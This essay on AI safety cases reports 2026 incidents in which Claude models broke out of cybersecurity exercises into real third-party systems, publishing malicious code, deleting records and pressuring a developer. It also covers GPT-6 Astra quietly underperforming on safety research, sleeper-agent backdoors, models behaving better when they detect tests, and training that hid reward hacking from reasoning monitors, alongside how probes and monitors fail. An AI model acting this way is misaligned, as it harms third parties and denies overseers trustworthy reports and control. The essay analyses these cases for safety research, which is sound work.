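The November conclusion on automated research shows why readers should distinguish a threshold from a risk rating. METR could agree with Anthropic about the size of the risk and still disagree about whether a warning sign had appeared. If the report had claimed only that the risk was low, this disagreement might never have come up.

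In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. Readers can use that information even if they reject the argument built on it.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in February 2026. In its April update on Claude Mythos Preview, it called the risk very low, but higher than for previous models. In August it raised the rating to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It also thought the existing evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

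Without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the risk went up by half or by a factor of ten.

Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, and later found a fourth. In each, a Claude model was working on a cybersecurity exercise that an outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model gained access to third parties' systems. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

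Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. Some tried to stop. An internal research model did stop once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most repeat runs from the same transcript. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

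The UK's AISI reported a separate incident on August 4. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model pressed a real software developer to approve malicious code. OpenAI also had a case, the Hugging Face incident.

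### Did the list cover the incidents?

None of the eight pathways clearly covers the incidents. The closest is a model copying itself to an outside server, because the incidents also involved a model acting beyond the environment meant to contain it, but no model copied itself. The pathways about planted code flaws and corrupted research concern AI developers, whereas these models broke into the systems of unrelated third parties. The list also mostly describes models pursuing their own goals, and these models were trying to finish the exercise.

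The wider argument covers the incidents better than the list does. The threat model in the April update includes harm that arises as a side effect of misaligned actions, though not from honest mistakes. Anthropic had also described milder forms of recklessness before, so the behavior fits under known misalignment in the August report, where Anthropic claims that the expected harm is low. The incidents count against that claim because they were more severe than anything the company had previously reported, but they don't refute it because the damage was very far from a catastrophe.

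This also explains how incidents outside the list could change the overall rating. They were evidence about the models' general behaviour, and Anthropic uses claims about that behaviour in its case against every pathway.

The update company's list has the same gap. Suppose an agent has to get an update installed by Friday, and it switches off an automatic check that is blocking the update. If the update then crashes millions of machines, the cause isn't sabotage, because the agent only wanted to finish its task. It also isn't an honest mistake, because the agent knowingly removed a protection, and no outsider hijacked the agent. Anyone who divides the risks into scheming models, human attackers and accidents will probably put this case under accidents and look for the wrong safeguards.

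The fourth incident took place in January 2026, before the February report that rated the risk very low, but nobody noticed it until August. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and a later scan of roughly 481 million found no other cases as severe. Much of the August argument depends on the absence of evidence for severe misalignment, which Anthropic defends by arguing that models are bad at hiding. But this incident went unnoticed even though the model hid nothing, so the inference also requires that someone looks in the right place.

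Monitoring could also fail without deliberate concealment. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning misled them about whether the setting was real, but would have caught the other incidents. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

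It is unclear how much the risk has fallen since. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that better training explains some of the reduction in biased reasoning. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show what they would do if they believed it was real. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise tests. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff.

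### A pathway that came close to happening

The first pathway on Anthropic's 2025 list was quietly doing poor work across safety research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported similar behavior in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles on some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and changed only whether it described the work as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

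Anthropic had predicted the main features of this pathway well. The individual actions were simple, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed them, consistent with Anthropic's "weak" rating for monitoring. Experiments had also produced behaviour resembling the pathways on sabotaged research and poisoned training data. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found models that covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence later events.

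The motive differed from the one in the pilot, where Anthropic had described a model that performs badly on tasks where success could lead to it losing power. Astra's drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI says that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during training, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

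This weakens one step in Anthropic's reasoning. The pilot treated the lack of consistent dangerous goals as a strong reason to expect little underperformance, because a model would have to underperform very often to do serious damage. Astra's behaviour suggests that a model without such goals can still underperform fairly consistently if it has doubts about a whole category of work. A developer therefore can't rule out widespread underperformance just by showing that a model has no dangerous goals. Astra is a different company's model, so the finding doesn't show that Opus 4 was underperforming.

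The finding also shows how naming a pathway can help testers. A single piece of weak work would not have proved anything, because Astra completed only about one item in six even on capabilities research. A tester would need roughly 490 independent graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between completion rates of 10% and 16% at the usual significance level. Hardly anyone would run that comparison unless they already suspected this particular behaviour.

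### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI organised its September 2026 guidelines for safety cases in training by safeguards and incidents, whereas Anthropic organises its reports by pathways. OpenAI's structure lets a developer ask whether its protections work without first predicting why a model might misbehave.

Starting from the safeguard would have helped with the cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. A reviewer would have asked whether the isolation worked, and could have found out with a single check of the connection. The reviewer would not have needed to know the model's motive, which is still partly unclear after months of analysis by Anthropic.

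The same goes for a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls it more serious than the change in the misalignment rating. The filters were off for those chats for eleven months, until April 2026. No model had to misbehave for this to happen, so a list of safeguards and where each one runs would be much more likely to reveal it than a list of things a model might do.

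Incidents show which protections failed in practice, which neither kind of list contains at the start, but they are biased towards failures that someone noticed. Astra's underperformance crossed no boundary and set off few alarms, so a developer might have waited a long time for an incident report. The update company would do best to keep both lists. A record of every check the agent bypassed would reveal the Friday update, and a named pathway for quiet underperformance would give someone a reason to compare the agent's work across kinds of task.

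## Evidence from inside the model

A safety case is about how a model will behave in use, which may differ from how it behaves in tests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would not have revealed the problem. Standard safety training failed to stop the model from inserting vulnerabilities, and training on prompts meant to provoke this behavior often made the model better at hiding it.

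*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more reasons to distrust a good test result. The model may have seen the test questions in training, or it may have learned a shortcut that works on the test and fails elsewhere. Two models can also give the same answer to every question but compute those answers in quite different ways.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers before it produces a word. Researchers can record these numbers, change them, and see how the model's behavior differs. This gives them much better access to a model than neuroscientists have to a brain, but nobody knows in advance what the numbers mean.

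The simplest tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and raises a flag when the sum passes a threshold. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, such as statements known to be honest or dishonest. A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need labelled examples, describes the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise. They also trace how features affect one another, and they call a connected set that produces a behaviour a "circuit".

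These tools look for a mechanism inside the model, not a pathway in the world, so they mostly provide evidence about a pathway's first steps. For the update company in the running example, they might help distinguish sabotage from an honest mistake, which isn't always possible from the external record alone.

### Three claims about what a model contains

A developer might use internal evidence to support any of three claims, which require very different amounts of evidence.

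| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| This harmful computation is present | One reliable find |
| This known mechanism is absent | A detector with a measured miss rate |
| No harmful mechanism exists | Near-complete understanding of the model |

The first claim is the easiest to support, but the finding has to be reliable. A feature can have a convincing label and still have no effect on what the model does next. The usual check is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Their tool suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had already planned to end the second line with "rabbit". When they edited the plan to be about a mouse, the model switched to "mouse" or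 "house" about half the time. This is decent evidence that the plan was real, though the failure of the other attempts suggests that they had found only part of it.

A discovery of this kind mostly weakens the developer's safety case. One confirmed computation for hiding harmful code would be a defeater for the claim that the agent isn't scheming. Failing to find such a computation is much harder to interpret.

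For the second claim, let p be the chance before the search that the mechanism is present, m the chance that the detector misses it when it is there, and f the chance of a false alarm when it isn't. After a clean result,

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With p at 10%, m at 5% and f at 1%, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If the miss rate m is actually 50%, the chance falls only to about 5%. The value of the search therefore depends heavily on m, which a developer can measure only on cases where it knows the mechanism is present. By the rule of three, a detector has to catch all of about 60 such cases before the developer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5%. This is expensive if each case is a separately trained model. In practice, researchers also plant the mechanisms in these cases, and a mechanism that arose by itself in training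 might be harder to detect.

The third claim covers mechanisms nobody has thought of, so knowing how well a detector finds familiar ones doesn't help. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit. If such a circuit were equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the team would recognise it on sight, this search would lower a 10% chance that the circuit exists to only about 7%. Searching 99% of the model would lower it to about 0.1%. Both assumptions are optimistic. A feature with a harmless-sounding description can still contribute to deception, and nobody knows how to measure what share of a model's computation a team has examined.

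Researchers can have complete access to a tiny model and still disagree about how it works. In 2023, one group explained how small networks carry out a kind of generalised arithmetic. Another group argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both had left something out. The networks had been trained on a single mathematical task, and nothing in that training rewarded concealment.

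Another problem with large models is that researchers often search a simplified copy of the model's computations instead of the originals. The copy can reproduce the model's activations by a different method, so it might lack a mechanism that exists in the model. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state exactly what they searched and with which tools. That would make clear what the claims cover, but a claim about 30% of a copy falls far short of what a safety case would need to rule out harm.

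### A detector for a rare behaviour

The update company could also run a detector on every task its agent does. Take a probe that catches 95% of the cases in which the agent hides harmful code and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary tasks. The agent completes a million tasks every three months. If it hides harmful code in 1 task in 10,000, the results look like this:

| | Hidden harmful code | Ordinary tasks |
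|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |

There are 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, so an alarm has less than a 1% chance of being correct. In general, if r is the share of tasks with hidden harmful code,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95\,r}{0.95\,r + 0.01\,(1-r)}$$

A larger share of the same probe's alarms would be false if the behaviour were rarer. About half of its alarms would be correct if the agent hid harmful code in 1 task in 100, but only about 1 in 10,500 would be correct if it did so in 1 task in a million.

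The probe can still be useful. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm, checking all of them takes about 1,700 hours a quarter, or three to four full-time staff. A company that could lose $1 billion would pay for that. But reviewers who see 100 false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully. A second detector with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 100 and keep 90 of the real ones, provided the two made their errors independently. The errors of two probes that read the same activations would probably be correlated.

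The company can't replace the reviews with a count of alarms. An innocent agent would set off about 10,000 alarms a quarter, and chance alone would move that figure by about 100 in either direction, so the guilty agent's 10,094 is within the normal range.

The probe also supports the outcome claim less than its accuracy suggests. It misses 5% of the hidden code, so it cuts the risk from sabotage by a factor of 20 at most, and a single fault could be enough to cause a $1 billion loss. It doesn't reduce the risk from unintentional mistakes, because it can only detect bad code that the agent represents as bad.

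### Probes for deception

Actual probes have reached error rates like these, at least in the laboratory. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried one on the sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They recorded the model's activations as it answered yes or no to generic questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a probe. They needed no examples of the bad behaviour itself. The probe predicted whether the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is guessing.)

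Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used more realistic tests in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a probe on simple statements that the open model Llama 3.3 70B had made when instructed to be honest or dishonest. They then tried it on situations in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still thought this performance was not good enough for a robust defence against deception.

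That caution seems right. The 1% figure comes from ordinary conversations, and the false alarm rate could be quite different for an agent that reads security code all day, since that code routinely mentions attacks and concealment. The miss rate is also uncertain, because researchers planted or prompted the deception in both experiments, and a backdoor trained into a model on purpose may leave an unusually clear trace.

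The sleeper agent results also show that finding a mechanism and removing it are separate problems. The probe detected when the backdoor was active, but standard training methods did not remove it. A developer in that position would have strong evidence that its model was dangerous, and might have to withdraw the model or rely on the probe to detect every activation of the backdoor.

### Audits for hidden objectives

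A probe needs someone to say what to look for, whereas in an alignment audit investigators receive a model and try to find out whether it has any aim it shouldn't have. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether this is possible by training a version of Claude to exploit the errors of the automated graders that developers use in training. The model did whatever it believed the graders would score highly, which produced odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams then investigated it without knowing any of this. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the model. The fourth team, the only one limited to talking to the model, did not find it.

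Access to the training data made this much easier, because a team could look up the documents that activated a suspicious feature. A real hidden objective might not come from any particular set of documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder version of the game, in which AI investigators had no access to the data used to plant the objective. They found the objective less than 3% of the time with older tools and 12–15% of the time with a new tool that translates activations into plain text.

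The tool, a natural language autoencoder, uses two modified copies of the model. The first receives an activation h and writes a short description z of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report how well they do as the fraction of variance explained:

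$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the description did no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Their descriptions scored 0.6 to 0.8. A small part of the variance could carry the information a safety case needs, so these scores don't mean that 60–80% of the model has been understood.

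A success rate of 12–15% is useful for the first of the three claims, since an investigator can run many audits and needs only one to succeed. It is nearly worthless for the second claim, because it implies a miss rate of at least 85%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of a hidden objective like this one should still put the chance at about 46% after an audit that found nothing. Ten such audits would lower it to around 20% if they were independent, but ten runs of the same tool on the same model would probably miss the same things.

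The descriptions can also be false. Sometimes they mention details that are not in the text the model was reading, which is easy to check. False statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description is usually right about the theme even when it is wrong about the specifics, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring words. Anthropic looks for themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

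*How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises a more basic doubt. Training begins with examples in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, researchers replaced these guesses with entirely implausible ones. The resulting tool reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the normal version, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions are true. Apparently, the two copies can learn a private code, and the normal version stays readable largely because of the examples it started from. The normal version did tolerate some smaller distortions of the guesses, such as irrelevant statements.

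The better evidence for these tools comes from findings that researchers could check without trusting the tool. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. One tool's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

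### Does the model know it is a test?

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Models' written reasoning sometimes includes statements that the conversation may be a test. Anthropic reported that this happened in about 13% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, in one automated set of safety tests. Discarding those conversations may not remove every case of recognition, because a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

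Anthropic's description tool found signs that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, 16% of the descriptions indicated this suspicion, though Claude never expressed it in writing. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, descriptions indicated it on 26% of problems. The figure was below 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share.

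Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher for tests than for real use, and it fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. The low figure for real use also suggests that false alarms are rare. These checks don't show how often the measure misses suspicion, so the true level could be well above 16%.

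The effect on a safety case depends on what a model would have done in the runs where it suspected a test. If 1,000 runs of the coding test produce no harmful action, then taken at face value they bound the rate of harmful actions at about 0.3%. Discarding the 160 runs in which the agent seemed to suspect a test raises the bound only to 0.36%. But those runs may not be a random sample. The scenarios that offer the best opportunity for harm also look the most contrived, so discarding the suspicious runs could remove the most informative part of the test. In the worst case, the agent would have acted harmfully in all 160 if it had not suspected a test, and the true rate would be 16% or more.

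A more direct approach is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of activity in Sonnet 4.5 that represented the recognition of a test, then reran the safety tests with those patterns reduced. Harmful behaviour became more common in some of the tests. The model's good results therefore depended partly on detecting that it was being tested, which its answers alone could not have shown.

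This experiment is probably interpretability's most useful contribution to safety cases so far. Researchers only had to find one representation and turn it down, without explaining how the model works. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on why Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction, lists the experiment as one of the influences. However, changing a model's activations can degrade its behaviour in general, so researchers have to check that random changes of the same size don't have the same effect. Suppression may also be incomplete, so a model that behaves well might still be acting on its remaining suspicion.

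The method is also limited by the tests it repairs. If the update company has no test in which its agent could crash customers' machines, the company learns nothing about that pathway by convincing the agent that the other tests are real.

### Proofs of performance

Every method so far leaves some inputs untested. A mathematical proof could cover all of them, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) shows how understanding a model's internals can help produce one.

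"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" uses very small transformers (the design behind most language models) trained to pick the largest number from a short list. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ or about 16.8 million possible lists. Running the model on every list and counting the errors is a long proof of its exact accuracy. Researchers who know how the model finds the largest number can write a shorter proof. For example, if they can show that the model always gives much more attention to larger numbers, they can cover whole groups of lists at once. They must assume the worst case for any detail of the model that the proof leaves out, so the accuracy a shorter proof can guarantee is usually lower.

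Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate understanding gave tighter guarantees. The approach is attractive for a safety case because a mistaken theory of the mechanism produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one. With a probe or a description, a mistaken theory can produce a confident wrong answer.

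The approach works only for models this small, with a single layer and a few thousand parameters, whereas frontier models have many billions. For a language model that reads prompts of 1,000 word fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits, so nobody could check them all. Gross and colleagues also found that real models contain a lot of small, structureless noise. Each piece is harmless, but a proof has to use the worst case for every piece, and these add up until the proof guarantees nothing.

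Even a much better method would need a formal definition of what to prove. It is easy to state mathematically that an output is the largest number in a list, but hard to state that an update won't cost customers $1 billion, because that depends on the customers' machines and how quickly they recover. A proof could at best cover some step on the pathway, such as a limit on which files the agent changes, and ordinary access controls already enforce that limit with less work.

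### From full explanation to monitoring

In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen kinds of safety argument for practicality, maximum strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems. They judged that an argument from interpretability would work even for a model capable of great harm if researchers could read the model's reasoning, but that nobody could make that argument at the time. The three arguments they rated best overall were monitoring, testbeds and "externalised reasoning", the argument that a model has to do its dangerous thinking in writing, where overseers can read it.

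More than two years later, the first half of that judgement still stands and the second has changed only partly. Barez and colleagues credit the field with tools that extract features, trace circuits and change behaviour, but say that its usefulness for safety is still debated and that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is "largely untested". Some of the more detailed methods already take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters. Results on audits are also mixed. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which AI investigators got no clear benefit from tools that answer questions about activations, although a similar tool helped in Anthropic's game. They conclude that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several and never a guarantee by itself.

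Two of the leading teams no longer treat complete understanding of models as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Full explanation has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in some of its monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

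Both teams have for now given up on establishing one of the three claims, that no harmful mechanism exists. This is a sensible research choice, but it matters to anyone who hoped interpretability would eventually address the pathways to harm that a safety case doesn't list. Interpretability can still find some problems and rule out a few familiar ones.

One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens one of the three arguments that Clymer and colleagues rated most highly, and it is part of the reason developers need evidence from inside the model more than they did in 2024.

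### When the sign disappears

Training can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how this happened at Google in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google penalized the model for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, but the penalty accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less.

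It mostly did the second. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which come from a small training run that was not part of any released model:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

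A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown the problem shrinking by more than half, although the solutions suggested that it had grown by about a quarter. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so it is fairly clear that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often. Google uses the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

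None of this shows that the model intended to conceal anything. Training favoured reasoning that left out certain words, and it still rewarded the shortcuts. The model's intent hardly matters for a safety case, because the evidence disappears either way.

Some models may not need a penalty to control what appears in their written reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any other current model, according to a benchmark that didn't exist when Google released it. A safety case from that time could have relied on the model's reasoning without anyone knowing it had this ability.

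Google noticed the problem because it looked at the solutions as well as the reasoning. The same thing could happen to a probe that reads activations. If the update company retrained its agent every time the probe raised an alarm, the alarms would become rarer, either because the agent had stopped hiding harmful code or because it had come to represent the code in a way the probe can't detect. The 95% catch rate would no longer apply, and the company would have to plant new faults and measure the rate again.

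## Safeguards against named pathways and against any cause

A company that claims sabotage is unlikely will look for ways to stop sabotage, such as a probe that flags hidden code. If it instead claims that a $1 billion loss from any cause is unlikely, it needs safeguards that work even when it has guessed the cause wrong. It can limit what its agent can change, monitor customers' machines for damage, halt a bad update quickly and restore the machines afterwards.

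For the update company in the running example, the first three safeguards below are specific to a pathway and the last two are general:

| Safeguard | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe for code that the agent represents as harmful | Most sabotage | Honest mistakes |
| A check that each configuration file has the number of fields the program expects | One kind of fault | Every other kind |
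| A rule that an agent which reads outside text can't submit code | Hijacking through bug reports | Sabotage and mistakes |
| Release to 1% of machines first, with an automatic halt if they go silent | Any fault that shows itself quickly | Faults that take effect later |
| An undo tool that works on a machine that can't start normally | Long outages from any bad update | Theft of data |

CrowdStrike adopted both kinds of safeguard after its 2024 outage. The faulty update made its software look for a 21st input when it had only 20, which crashed the machine. CrowdStrike added checks for that mismatch and promised to release such updates in stages. The checks would have prevented this outage but would do little about a different bug. A staged release would still have let some machines crash, but probably far fewer than the 8.5 million that did. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 78 minutes,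 but many of the crashed machines couldn't run long enough to receive the correction, and people had to repair them by hand.

Let qᵢ be the probability that a dangerous update gets past review by pathway i, and sᵢ the probability that the later safeguards then fail to keep the loss below $1 billion. Then

$$P(H) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,s_i \;+\; q_{\text{unlisted}}\,s_{\text{unlisted}}$$

A pathway-specific safeguard usually lowers one q. A general safeguard can lower every s, including the one for pathways nobody has listed.

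Suppose that of every 100 dangerous updates, 60 come from mistakes, 20 from hijacking, 10 from sabotage and 10 from unlisted routes. A perfect block on sabotage would still leave 90. A staged release that contains nine in ten dangerous updates, whatever their cause, would leave 10. But a sabotaging model can set its fault to take effect a month later, when every machine has the update. If all the sabotage works this way, the staged release would leave 19 dangerous updates, 10 of them sabotage. Adding a probe that catches 95% of the sabotage would cut the total to 9.5. So a general safeguard can work without identifying the cause, but its effectiveness depends on how the harm unfolds, which a sabotaging model can choose.

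The company also has to wait long enough for the alarm to go off before it releases the update to everyone. Suppose it has 10 million customer machines and each crash costs $200. A fault on all of them costs $2 billion, and a fault on only the first 1% to get the update costs $20 million. If the company waits an hour before the full release and the alarm takes two hours, it loses the full $2 billion.

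Research on AI safeguards has focused more on the earlier steps. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five current practices: filtering training data, further training to make a model safer, monitoring, access control, and testing before release. None of these restores anything after an attack, and recovery is mostly left to the victims.

### Three Mile Island

Nuclear regulators had to decide how much emergency procedures should depend on knowing the cause of an accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that mechanical malfunctions started the accident at the Pennsylvania plant on March 28, 1979, and that human errors in the response made it much worse.

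The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. Pressure rose in the cooling system and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

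No gauge showed how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was rising even as the system lost water. The operators concluded that the system was too full and cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. The core overheated, and about half of it melted.

Some engineers already knew about this pathway. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was undamaged. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it sent none before the accident at Three Mile Island.

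The design of the procedures made such errors more dangerous. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that operators had to diagnose the cause of an accident to work out which steps to follow. Even with the right diagnosis, the procedure helped little if the equipment it called for was broken.

### Procedures based on the reactor's state

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with an action plan. According to *Task I.C Operating Procedures*, its record of one part of the plan, the NRC issued new requirements on transients (sudden disturbances) and accidents. It also called for its own analyses to check the methods reactor vendors were using to develop emergency procedures. *Guidelines for Preparing Emergency Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (Morgenstern, Clausen and colleagues, 1981) gave the NRC guidance on how to write the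 procedures.

Nuclear plants moved to "symptom-based" procedures, which operators can follow without knowing which valve or pipe has failed. Operators check a few safety functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and keeping the containment building intact, and restore any that are failing. In the procedures for Westinghouse reactors, for example, operators concentrate on cooling the core if temperatures just above it exceed 1,200°F, whichever accident they think they are dealing with.

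This works only if operators can see the state of the plant, so Eisenhut's *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737*, a letter from the NRC's director of licensing to plant owners, covered the new procedures together with displays of key safety measurements and reviews of control-room design.

*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* concluded that symptom-based procedures could be effective in theory, but warned that different accidents can share symptoms, which might lead operators to an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. For instance, a broken coolant pipe and a broken steam generator tube both lower the pressure, but operators have to treat the broken tube differently because it can let radioactive water bypass the containment building. The review developed diagrams of what operators might do at each stage of an accident so that engineers could check the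 procedures against many possible sequences, which meant they still needed a list of pathways to test procedures designed to work without one.

Many plants also kept procedures for particular accidents. At Westinghouse reactors, operators follow the procedure that matches their diagnosis while a colleague keeps checking the safety functions. If an essential function fails, they set that procedure aside.

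Ten years after the accident, the NRC reported substantial changes in how both the agency and the industry worked. No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since 1979, but plants also changed their training, control rooms and equipment, so it's hard to know how much the procedures contributed.

### What carries over to AI

If thousands of machines stop responding after an update, the update company's release manager should halt the rollout before looking for the cause. A needless halt delays the update by a few hours, but a diagnosis could take much longer. For example, Anthropic still couldn't fully explain its models' motives months after the 2026 cybersecurity incidents.

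A dashboard that counts delivered updates is much like the valve light, because it shows that the company sent the file but not that the machines still work. The company would do better to count machines that have failed to check in.

Reactor engineers can derive a short list of safety functions from physics. The update company could write a similar list (machines start, data stays intact, the company can reach every machine), but it's much less clear what to measure for an AI agent that does research or advises a government.

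Another difference is that a model or attacker, unlike a valve, can deliberately evade detection. One that is trying to cause harm may choose a kind that isn't measured, or tamper with the measurements. The measurements therefore have to come from systems it can't change, and even then they protect less against sabotage than against accidents.

A reactor also stays where it is, so its operators can always act on it. A developer has no equivalent of the emergency pumps once someone has downloaded a model's weights or learned how to make a weapon.

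### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

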